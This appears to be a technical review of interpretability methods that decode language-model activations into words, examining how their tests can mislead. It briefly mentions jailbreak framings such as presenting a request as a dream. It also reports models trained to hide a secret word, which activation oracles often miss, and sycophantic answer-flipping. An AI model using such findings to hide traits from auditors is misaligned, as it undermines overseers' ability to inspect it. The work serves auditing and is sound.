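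Sparsity barely reduced performance on questions about users. After 36 million tokens of pretraining, the decoder matched a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations on gender and age, two attributes left out of the fine-tuning. On harder tasks, the bottleneck sometimes lost important information. Huang and colleagues tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked each decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the trick presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder with the bottleneck recognised the harmful request 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. But when the trick scattered the request across a word game, removing the bottleneck after training more than tripled the decoder's success rate. These figures are somewhat optimistic for all methods, because Huang and colleagues reported the best of three question wordings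 for each.

Without its bottleneck, this decoder has the same architecture as LatentQA, and it was trained on the same data, but it performed substantially better on these tricks. Huang and colleagues suggest that training through the bottleneck had made it more sensitive to fine distinctions. It also did better when they added the direction for one of 58 concepts to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. The message doesn't mention the concept, so, as with the secret words, the decoder could not have found the answer by recovering the text.

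## Checking whether the decoder answers from the input text or its own knowledge

In the "Hi." and secret-word tests, the encoder's input did not contain the answer. Such tests are unusual, and many benchmarks for verbalizers ask questions that can be answered by reading the input. Li and colleagues ran several experiments, including the one with invented biographies, to find out how much the encoder contributes to such answers. Four of these experiments are also good tests for other verbalizers.

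The study tested a LatentQA decoder, called the trained verbalizer below, which receives the activations of every token at one layer, and Patchscopes, which reads a single activation. In most experiments, the encoder and decoder came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, either Llama or Ministral.

### Test 1: Replace the activations with the input text

The benchmark consists of short passages with a question about each. For example, the encoder processes a fragment about the iPhone 4s, and the decoder has to name the company that developed the phone. In other tasks, the decoder has to name a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport or position, or a star's constellation. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

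For the baseline, Li and colleagues put the passage and the question into the prompt of the original model and gave it no activations. The gain from activations is then

$$\text{gain} = \text{score with activations} - \text{score with text only}.$$

| Decoder | Llama | Gain | Ministral | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | | 0.68 | |
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −0.07 |
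| Patchscopes | 0.38 | −0.26 | 0.27 | −0.41 |

On average, the activations were no more useful than the passage itself. But these averages give all six tasks equal weight, although the smallest has 36 examples and the largest has 1,344. If every example counts equally, the trained verbalizer scores about 0.05 higher than the text-only model on Llama and about 0.03 lower on Ministral. The advantage on Llama comes from the two tasks about athletes, where the verbalizer scored 0.07 and 0.08 higher.

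That could be a small amount of real information from the encoder, but answer length could also explain it. Chat models tend to be wordy and may not reach the answer within 20 tokens, while the LatentQA training teaches short answers. A fairer baseline is a text-only copy with the same fine-tuning, like the one Bauer and colleagues tried.

Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

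A verbalizer can use the activations even when its gain is zero. Its prompt did not contain the passage, so the information about the iPhone could only have come from the activations. But the encoder and decoder both store the fact that Apple makes the iPhone, so we can't tell from the benchmark which of them supplied "Apple".

### Test 2: Rebuild the text and answer from that

A verbalizer that does no better than a model reading the text may be reading the text too. Text inversion has two steps:

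$$\hat{x} = R(h), \qquad a = D(\hat{x}, q),$$

where $R$ rebuilds the text $\hat{x}$ from the activations $h$ and $D$ answers the question $q$. A verbalizer can do both inside one network without ever writing out $\hat{x}$, so its answers look the same as those of a decoder that reads the encoder's own conclusions.

In principle, the activations nearly always contain enough information to recover the input text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same set of final-layer activations. The difficulty is computing the text efficiently. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a method that recovers the exact prompt without training a decoder.

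Li and colleagues tested how well an ordinary trained network can rebuild the input text from activations. They trained models on layer-15 activations from 8.8 million web passages, then applied them to the benchmark, which the models had never seen. Given all the activations, the models rebuilt the text nearly verbatim, with a BLEU score of 95. BLEU measures overlap in word sequences, and a score of 100 is a perfect match.

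With a single activation, the best BLEU score was 13. The rebuilt text usually kept the sentence's structure but lost the names. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama model that had no access to the activations. These are the averages over the six tasks:

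| Method | All activations | Single activation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | |
| Patchscopes, correct if any of 32 outputs is | | 0.38 |
| Patchscopes, one output | | 0.10 |
| Text rebuilt by Llama | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Text rebuilt by T5, a smaller model | | 0.31 |

Given all the activations, text inversion matched the verbalizer's average. Given one activation, it did worse than Patchscopes under the usual scoring, which inserts the activation at each of the decoder's 32 layers in turn and counts a success if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. When Patchscopes had only one attempt, it did much worse than text inversion, but that attempt inserted the activation at the decoder's first layer, which may be a poor place for it.

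After fine-tuning on LatentQA, the text reader named the athlete's sport from the nearly verbatim text only 39% of the time, compared with 76% for the ordinary model. A text-only baseline should therefore include both versions, and the decoder should be compared with the better one.

These results show that text inversion could produce the verbalizer's score, but not that the verbalizer works this way. Comparing individual answers would be more informative. For example, if the rebuilt text replaces Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium and the verbalizer places the team in London, the verbalizer is probably using the same faulty text.

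*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses the two steps as its method. One model rebuilds the text without seeing the question, and another answers from the rebuilt text alone. Anyone can then read the text that an answer was based on, but facts the encoder added reach the second model only if they appear in that text.

### Test 3: Give the encoder facts that the decoder lacks

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the encoder learned the facts from these roughly 36,000 texts. The decoder never saw them. There are three versions of the data set, called PersonaQA:

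| Version | Example | What a decoder can guess from |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | The name, and which answers are common |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | Which answers are common |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | Nothing |

At test time, the encoder processes only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder has to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for", with the activations in place of the name. The input does not contain the answer, so recovering its text perfectly would yield only a name.

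These are the averages over the six attributes for Llama:

| Decoder | PersonaQA | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Trained verbalizer | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

On the ordinary version, the trained verbalizer did more than twice as well as the text-only model. From Test 1 alone, one would conclude that the activations had contributed something, but shuffling the facts removed nearly all of that advantage. On Ministral, the verbalizer named the country correctly 100% of the time with matching facts and 1% of the time with shuffled ones.

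In a variation on this test, Li and colleagues took the encoder that had learned the shuffled facts and scored the verbalizer against the original ones. The verbalizer gave the country that fitted the name 94% of the time. The encoder had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz was from France, but the decoder evidently recovered the name and made its own guess. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a decoder can override what the encoder has learned, and the check requires no extra computation.

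Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games in the shuffled version, both significantly better than the text-only model. This looks like privileged information, but the scoring rule explains most of it. If each of 32 independent outputs is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ this is already 0.27. The real outputs are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. Li and colleagues also checked directly by prompting a Llama model 32 times without any activations and accepting any correct answer. It scored 0.19 on both attributes. They attribute the remaining difference to the chat model's wordiness.

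The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy could mean either that the decoder didn't read the facts from the activations or that it had no words for them. The encoder had learned the invented facts reasonably well, completing sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" correctly 50–92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But the decoder had never seen the word "Veloria", so even if an activation clearly represented that country, the decoder's training would not have taught it to produce the name.

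The shuffled version tests whether the decoder answers from the input text better than the invented version does, because every answer is a word the decoder has already learned. However, only the shuffled version needs a baseline for guessing.

An encoder that has just processed "My name is Gravos Brixuna" also probably won't retrieve Brixuna's favourite board game, and it isn't fair to mark a verbalizer wrong for missing a fact that the encoder has stored but not retrieved.

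### Test 4: Give the decoder facts that the encoder lacks

For the reverse case, Li and colleagues made a larger invented data set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained the decoder on 160 of them before its LatentQA fine-tuning. The encoder was an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on any of the 200. A verbalizer that reported only information stored in the encoder would score zero.

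The trained verbalizer averaged 0.27, with scores from 0.12 to 0.45, while Patchscopes averaged 0.37, with scores from 0.24 to 0.50. Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder reports its own knowledge instead of the encoder's.

That conclusion needs a guessing baseline. With ten equally common answers, a decoder that has learned the list and picks one at random scores 0.10. It scores higher if some answers are more common than others and it always gives the most common one. Patchscopes gets 32 attempts, so it could score 0.37 by luck if it named only about four different answers from the list of ten.

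The scores are also too low for a decoder that reliably recovers the name and recalls facts about the person. Before the LatentQA fine-tuning, the decoder could complete 66–97% of the facts about the people it was trained on, except for countries, where it completed 14%. The fine-tuning may have erased some of this knowledge, but the average score of 0.27 suggests that the decoder rarely both recovered the name and recalled the fact.

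A related experiment makes it look even more likely that the decoders were guessing. It used an encoder that had learned facts about all 200 people and tested the decoders on the 40 people missing from their own training data.

| Method | Only the encoder knows the people | Only the decoder knows the people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Logistic probe | 0.25 | |

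The score was almost the same whichever model had learned about the people. The simplest explanation is that training on the data set taught the decoder which foods and sports exist in the invented world, and it mostly guessed from those lists. Li and colleagues interpret the score of 0.24 as evidence that a verbalizer can describe the encoder's facts once it has learned similar ones. But they had also cut the number of possible answers, so guessing alone would raise the score above zero. Giving the same decoder random noise instead of the activations would show how much guessing raises it.

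The logistic probe has the same problem. It was trained on one activation from each of 160 people and tested on the other 40, and its accuracy ranged from 0.18 (7 of 40 correct) to 0.38 (15 correct). If the answers are equally common, guessing gets at least 7 right about 10% of the time, so the lowest score is only weak evidence that the probe does better than chance. Getting 15 right would be very unlikely by chance, unless one food was much more popular than the others.

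The probe may also have missed information in the activations. It had about 16 training examples per answer for an activation with 4,096 numbers, and fitting ran for only five passes, which may have been too few. Li and colleagues consider it more likely that the information in the probe's answers came from the activations than from the probe itself. That is reasonable because a logistic probe starts with no information about foods or sports. But it can learn which answers are common, and a control with shuffled labels would measure that effect.

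### All four combinations of knowledge

Tests 3 and 4 are two cells of a two-by-two design in which the encoder either has the facts or lacks them, and so does the decoder. Li and colleagues ran three of the four combinations in another experiment on the shuffled facts. The encoder processed a name, and an untrained decoder described the person after receiving the activation at the matching layer:

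| Encoder has the facts | Decoder has the facts | Accuracy, layers 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.01–0.03 |
| Yes | No | 0.02–0.03 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.19–0.35 |

Giving the facts to the encoder alone changed nothing. The table has no scores for a decoder that has the facts paired with an encoder that lacks them, which would directly show whether the decoder can answer without the encoder's knowledge. But when both models had the facts, accuracy was already 0.31 at layer 1, where the encoder has barely begun to process the name. This strongly suggests that the decoder continued the processing from that layer and did most of the retrieval itself.

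Li and colleagues got poor results with a decoder from another model family, which might seem a cleaner choice because it shares no weights with the encoder. They trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, and it averaged only 0.08 on the benchmark from Test 1. For a passage about paella from the Balearic Islands, it gave the country of origin as Japan. Ministral can answer most of these questions from the text, so it probably had trouble reading Llama's activations. Li and colleagues caution that better training might fix this.

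### Answers that come from the question

The decoder can also take its answer from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues added wrong suggestions to the questions and found that the trained verbalizer sometimes adopted them. When they gave it activations from a passage about a New Zealand coin and insisted in the question that the currency must be the shekel, it gave the shekel as its answer. When they suggested the forint more tentatively, it correctly answered "the New Zealand dollar".

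Neutral rewording of the questions lowered the trained verbalizer's accuracy by 0.044 on average, but one rewording cut the score on the task about dishes by as much as 60%. Comparisons between encoders should therefore use identical questions, and a result that depends on a single wording is weak evidence.

### Facts that do reach the decoder

The results from activation oracles seem to contradict all this. On their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, Karvonen and colleagues got about 14% accuracy from the oracles for open models and 35% from the one for Claude Haiku 3.5, although the oracles had never learned the facts. Many answers in that data set apply to only three to five of the 100 people, so a random guess would seldom be right. But some answers are more common than others, and always giving the most common one would be a useful baseline for the 14%.

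The evidence from secret words is stronger. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran identical text through three copies of the same base model, each fine-tuned with a different secret word. The verbalizer, trained only on the base model's activations, named each copy's own word at 12–25% of token positions. If it had only been reconstructing the input text, it would have given the same answer for all three copies.

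This kind of test also needs a separate check for guessing on each word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B copies that had other secret words, counting a description if any of four samples mentioned the word. A high score for the copy whose secret was "book" would therefore prove little.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a similar check for open-ended descriptions. They compare each description with the description of a closely related text that has a different answer.

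*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* bears on whether the decoder has to share the encoder's knowledge. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret words of fine-tuned copies 94% of the time in the most favourable setting. Oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time, and those trained on copies with other words named it 71% of the time. In this case, training on the encoder under study made the decoder worse. This may be because the secret was present in all its training examples, so it never had to distinguish the word's presence from its absence.

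Both sets of results can be right because the encoders and decoders differed in several ways. A secret-word encoder learns one fact. It uses that fact whenever it gives a hint, and the fact leaves traces in its activations even on unrelated requests. A PersonaQA encoder learns hundreds of facts and doesn't need most of them to process a name. The secret words are also ordinary words that the decoder learned in training, unlike "Veloria".

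One experiment by Li and colleagues fits the explanation that information gets through to the decoder when the encoder is about to use it. The encoder read a list of someone's shuffled attributes followed by "Their name is", so it was about to write the name. A decoder that had learned only the unshuffled facts produced part of the right name up to 14% of the time when reading activations from the last layers, though never the full name. It couldn't have worked out the name from its own facts, and it scored zero when the encoder had not learned the shuffled facts either.

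The decoders' training also differed. Li and colleagues trained theirs on LatentQA alone, while Karvonen and colleagues found that broader training helped on their version of PersonaQA for the open models. Broader training made no clear difference for Claude Haiku 3.5, so it can't account for the 35%. It also doesn't guarantee success. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles were at or near chance on three tasks where text inversion cannot help, such as predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem.

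One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would train an encoder on shuffled facts and read its activations at two points, after "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and after "Mohammad Aziz's favourite sport is". A well-fitted probe would show at which point the fact is readable. The researcher would then give both sets of activations to a LatentQA decoder and to a broadly trained oracle. If the earlier failures happened because the encoder hadn't retrieved the facts, both decoders should improve at the second point. If they happened because of narrow training, only the oracle should do well. The researcher would also ask both decoders the same questions about an encoder that never learned the facts, to measure how often they guess correctly.

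Scoring should use the list of possible answers rather than search for a word in free text. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that all four oracles they tested were more accurate on the secret-word task when they scored each candidate directly. This method also avoids penalising wordy answers and gives every decoder exactly one attempt.

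| Test | Error it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Text in place of activations | Crediting the activations with answers that the input text already provides |
| Answers from rebuilt text | Mistaking recovered input for the encoder's own conclusions |
| Shuffled facts in the encoder | Mistaking associations with names for the encoder's knowledge |
| Invented facts in the encoder | Counting lucky guesses of common answers |
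| Facts only in the decoder, with a baseline for guessing | Mistaking the decoder's knowledge for the encoder's |
| Equal number of attempts without activations | Rewarding a method for having many chances |
| Wrong suggestion in the question | Counting answers that come from the question |

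## Checking whether the answer follows the encoder's internal state

If a decoder reads the encoder's internal state, its answer should change when that state changes, even if the visible words stay the same. To test this, researchers choose a short passage $s$ and have the encoder process it after two different contexts, $c_1$ and $c_2$. They put the same question $q$ to the decoder $D$ both times and compare

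$$D(h(c_1,s),q) \quad \text{with} \quad D(h(c_2,s),q),$$

where $h(c,s)$ stands for the activations over $s$ after context $c$. The passage might be "That means we only need to", after a puzzle with all the necessary facts and after one that omits a fact. A decoder that recovers only the words of $s$ will give the same answer twice.

Both results are ambiguous. If the answer changes, the decoder may have recovered words from the context, because activations over $s$ also contain traces of earlier text. The researcher can rule this out by keeping the whole text fixed, context included, and changing the encoder's weights or adding a vector to its activations. If the answer stays the same, either the decoder missed the difference or the encoder didn't represent it at those tokens. A simple probe can help here by showing that the difference is readable from the activations.

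### Missing information and edited reasoning

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran this kind of test on the public oracle for Qwen3-32B. They wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, each with a complete version and one that lacked a key fact. For example, the complete version of one puzzle gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gave only its floor area. Qwen's written reasoning about the incomplete puzzles was visibly confused. They picked 54 neutral passages from the reasoning and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

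| Puzzle | Passage that supplied the activations | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the reasoning about the complete puzzle | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the reasoning about the incomplete puzzle | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The first and last rows have identical tokens but different contexts, and the oracle gave both the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information more than half the time when nothing was missing, and it never correctly named the missing fact. The apparent sensitivity to the encoder's confusion in the middle row (78%) disappeared once the tokens matched.

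This is good evidence that the oracle's verdicts didn't depend on the encoder's state, but weaker evidence that the oracle can't read such a state. The test had no probe to confirm that the activations over these few tokens reflected the missing fact, and Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their own benchmark, concede that the task may be impossible for oracles. Comparing verdicts also misses small changes, since the answer would still be "yes" if its probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

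Jakkli and colleagues also studied backtracking, where a model interrupts its own reasoning with something like "Wait, let me check that". They collected about 2,300 cases where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious, and asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained.

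The activations gave the oracle more information than the words at those positions alone. A language model that saw only those words got none of 181 cases right, though it got 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt. The short windows may also have lowered the oracle's accuracy, since the oracle in Bauer and colleagues' backtracking test did better with more activations.

To find out what the correct answers depended on, Jakkli and colleagues edited the reasoning before the backtrack and kept the probed tokens identical. In one case, Qwen had used an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, and the oracle described it as exploring algebraic identities. The edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle then correctly described uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit", but the words "units digit" came right before the probed tokens.

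The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of the 15 edited cases, each time by repeating a keyword from just before the probed tokens, as in this example. In five cases its answer didn't change, and in two it changed to something wrong. So the activations did affect the answers, but text inversion over a short distance would produce the same pattern.

Many answers were too vague for a test like this to work. Across 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning, a language model judge classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of most mathematical reasoning, so the oracle could give that answer in both conditions and be correct in both. Its specific answers were often wrong. For example, while Qwen worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering the number of eggs laid by two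 hens.

In another experiment, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes did just as well without activations as with them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen and already knows the censored facts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later workshop version of the study, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

### Changes that oracles do detect

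Oracles did much better when Jakkli and colleagues changed the activations directly. They added a vector for the concept "pirate" to Qwen's activations at increasing strengths. By a strength of 0.5, the model's replies were openly in pirate speech. At 0.15, its reply to a question about its day was nearly identical to the normal one, and a language model given the reply detected no change. Yet the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Text inversion can't explain this description, because the text contained nothing about the sea.

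The multiple-choice evidence is weaker. The oracle chose the right reason for a backtrack from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw the same tokens as text. With only 15 questions, that is a difference of three answers.

A larger test is to change the encoder's weights. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used copies of Qwen3-8B with the secret words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". In one condition, the user asked for a hint and every copy was forced to give the same neutral reply, such as "I understand." The oracle received only the activations over that reply. For copies fine-tuned only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the right word between 34% of the time for "leaf" and 98% for "book". It never named the word on unrelated prompts such as sums, so it wasn't simply answering "book" regardless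 of the input.

The same oracle almost always failed on copies that had also learned to refuse requests for the secret. With the same fixed replies, it named "book" 9% of the time and never named the other four words.

Both successes involve a change that affects many tokens in a similar way. Jakkli and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that narrow fine-tuning acts like adding a constant vector to the activations, which would make training on a secret word similar to adding the pirate vector. Confusion about one missing fact probably changes the activations much less, and the change depends on the context. Success with secret words is therefore a poor predictor of how well an oracle will read a model's short-lived internal states.

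### Fixed thresholds and the wording of questions

An oracle's probability of answering "Yes" can respond to a change in the encoder while its yes/no answer stays the same. Accuracy misses this response, but AUROC (often called AUC) can detect it because it compares the scores of cases with and without the property and needs no threshold. For example, an oracle that always answers "No" has an accuracy of 50% on balanced data, but its AUROC is 1 if it gives "Yes" a higher probability in every case with the property than in any case without it.

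Jakkli and colleagues tested for sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to please the user. They found about 200 everyday ethical dilemmas on which a hint about the user's preference reliably flipped Qwen's answer. Qwen's written reasoning then supported the new answer without mentioning the user. On a small set of ten prompts with the hint and ten without, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole response. A dense probe on the same activations scored 0.77.

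They scored the probe on its own training data, so 0.77 is probably too high. The oracle's score is also imprecise. If each prompt contributed one response, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{10+10+1}{12 \cdot 10 \cdot 10}} \approx 0.13,$$

so 0.60 is compatible with pure guessing and also with a moderately useful oracle.

Bauer and colleagues replied in June 2026 that the poor results were largely due to fixed thresholds. Their main example was the sycophancy task mentioned earlier, where accuracy was 0.50 and AUROC was 0.83. They also found that changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" could shift accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUROC stayed fairly stable.

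This is a good reason to stop reporting accuracy alone, but it doesn't explain the 0.60, which was already an AUROC. The reply would apply only if that AUROC was computed from written yes/no answers, which already have a threshold built in. Otherwise, the gap between 0.60 and 0.83 must have other causes, such as the different encoders, the choice of examples or the small sample. A threshold also doesn't explain why the oracle in the missing-information test never named the missing fact.

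A badly worded question can also hide information that the oracle is able to report. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, although the car has to be there. To check the oracle, Jo gave it activations that included the recommendation itself, so it only had to read back what the model had written.

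| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

A negative result therefore means little until the same wording has worked on a case with a known answer. Closed questions need a second check, because they force a choice even when the activations contain nothing relevant. Jo's oracle chose "drive" for 19 of 23 unrelated prompts, such as recipes, so "walk" is the more informative answer.

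Jo then used activations from just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, which Jo treats as preliminary evidence that the model had already settled on walking. But the oracle is a copy of Qwen3-8B, so it could recover the question from the activations and make the same mistake. The unrelated prompts don't test for this because they don't contain the question. The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that ended in "drive". Jo suggests that the model favoured walking at first and then switched, but an oracle that answered the question itself would produce the same result. Fine-tuning a copy of the encoder to recommend driving, then giving the oracle that copy's activations over identical text, would separate the two explanations.

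### When the decoder leaves out what it received

Besides giving answers that don't come from the encoder's state, decoders sometimes leave out information that the activations contain.

One cause is that generic words take up the probability that the secret word needs to appear in the answer. In the secret-word tests by Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, at least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 possible words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the 20 candidates on those same samples, the correct word came first 32–48% of the time, where chance is 5%.

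The result also depends on which layer the activations come from. In the same study, the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named 6% of the secrets from activations halfway through the encoder and 41% from those three quarters of the way through. Someone who tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no secret.

A third cause is the oracle's own training. The original Qwen3-8B oracle named secret words from the activations behind a hint 94% of the time, while oracles trained on a copy with the same secret did so 35% of the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* also examines where the word gets lost.

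The first step was to run the oracles on the activations and save the oracles' own activations at layer 33 of 36. Linear probes on these identified which of the five secrets the encoder had with about 93% accuracy for the fine-tuned oracles and 94% for the original one, compared with 20% by chance. The logit lens, which applies the oracle's output layer to the same activations, gave results that varied much more between oracles. In the original oracle, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 among some 152,000 tokens. Its rank was 8,788 in the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy and between 15 and 367 in the oracles trained on the other four words.

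So the information seems to reach the late layers without producing the right word, but the probes alone don't prove this. The probes used activations averaged over the oracle's written answer, so a consistent wrong guess such as "tree" could have been enough to identify the "leaf" copy. The training and test examples also came from the same encoder copies, so a probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of its secret.

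An intervention gives better evidence. An oracle's training changes only its adapter, so switching off the adapter in some layers removes the effect of training there. Doing this in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word in all five oracles, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The oracles must still have had usable information about the word, because removing part of their training could not otherwise have raised its probability. The recovery was only partial. The probability of "leaf" rose from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.63 in the original oracle. Switching off the adapter in the last six layers did not reliably help, which suggests that the damage happens in the middle layers, where the oracle starts to turn what it has read into an answer.

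The blind spot is in the oracle, not the encoder. When one encoder had learned both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a probability of 0.01 and "moon" 0.24. The original oracle gave them 0.06 and 0.32.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, found the same effect with broader traits. They gave one group of small language models a preference for Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines. An oracle trained on a model from the Italian-food group rarely detected that preference in the rest of the group, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle trained on a neutral model. An oracle trained on a model from the submarine group had the reverse problem.

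Their explanation, which they call speculative, starts by splitting each activation into two parts,

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every prompt and $\delta(x)$ depends on the prompt $x$. The training questions are about the content of the prompt, so the correct answers depend on $\delta(x)$ and never on $\mu$. The oracle learns to ignore $\mu$. If a preference for Italian food is present in every training activation, the oracle learns to ignore that as well.

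The secret-word results fit this account. When half of the encoder's fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, oracles named the secret from hints 66% of the time if they were trained on a copy of the encoder with the same secret, and 73% of the time if they were trained on copies with other secrets. Without the chat data, the gap was 36 points instead of 7. Ordinary chat presumably made the secret less constant in the activations.

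Researchers usually train one oracle on a model without the trait and reuse it on fine-tuned copies. A real audit may have no such model, for example if the trait emerged in pretraining, and the trait may then be present in everything the oracle sees during training. If a cleaner earlier version of the model exists, training the oracle on that version is safer. In either case, an oracle's failure to mention something is not evidence that the encoder lacks it. Researchers who suspect a particular trait can look for it with a labelled probe or by scoring candidate answers, but neither method will find a trait that nobody has thought of.

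### Measuring an oracle's confidence

Oracles write right and wrong answers in the same assured tone, so Torrielli and colleagues looked for a better measure of confidence. They compared five methods on four oracles, from the Qwen and Gemma families, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples per method and oracle. They used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To test whether confidence can serve as a probability, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

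$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers are in group $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are that group's accuracy and mean confidence. If an oracle is right in 60% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, that group has an error of 0.20.

These are the lowest and highest results across the four oracles:

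| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers, temperature 1 | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" for confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
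| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence number an oracle writes is useless for telling whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. For Qwen3.6-27B, the number was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. But the probability of the label "very high" helped predict whether the answer was right on all four oracles. The oracle's internal computation evidently contains some information about its reliability that is missing from the written number.

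When a researcher can list the candidate answers, scoring them is the best method. On every oracle, at least 90% of the answers in the more confident half were correct. For free text, agreement between samples is the safest choice, but its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across the four oracles. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers are enough to choose the temperature, by picking the one at which average agreement matches accuracy on those words.

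An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates and no labelled examples. The auditor can still use agreement and answer probability to decide which answers to check first, but treating either as the probability that an answer is correct is risky. A temperature tuned on secret words may not suit questions about goals or deception, because all the calibration data come from one guessing game.

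High confidence doesn't rule out a blind spot either. Given activations from hints about "leaf", the original oracle in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* assigned an average probability of 0.80 to its first-choice word and 0.63 to "leaf". The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy was slightly more confident in its first choice, at 0.86, but assigned only 0.28 to "leaf".

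## Training a decoder by reconstructing activations from text

Activation oracles are trained on questions with known answers, but nobody has a known correct description of what an activation represents. A natural language autoencoder is therefore trained on unlabelled activations. One language model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Its verbalizer, the model that describes activations, is first trained on LatentQA-style questions and on predicting nearby tokens, as Lek and colleagues describe,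 and then on the same reconstruction task.

### The round trip

The encoder stays frozen, and the other two models start as copies of it. Each round trip has four steps:

1. The encoder processes a text. Researchers save the activation $h$ of one token at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with a rescaled $h$ in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages.
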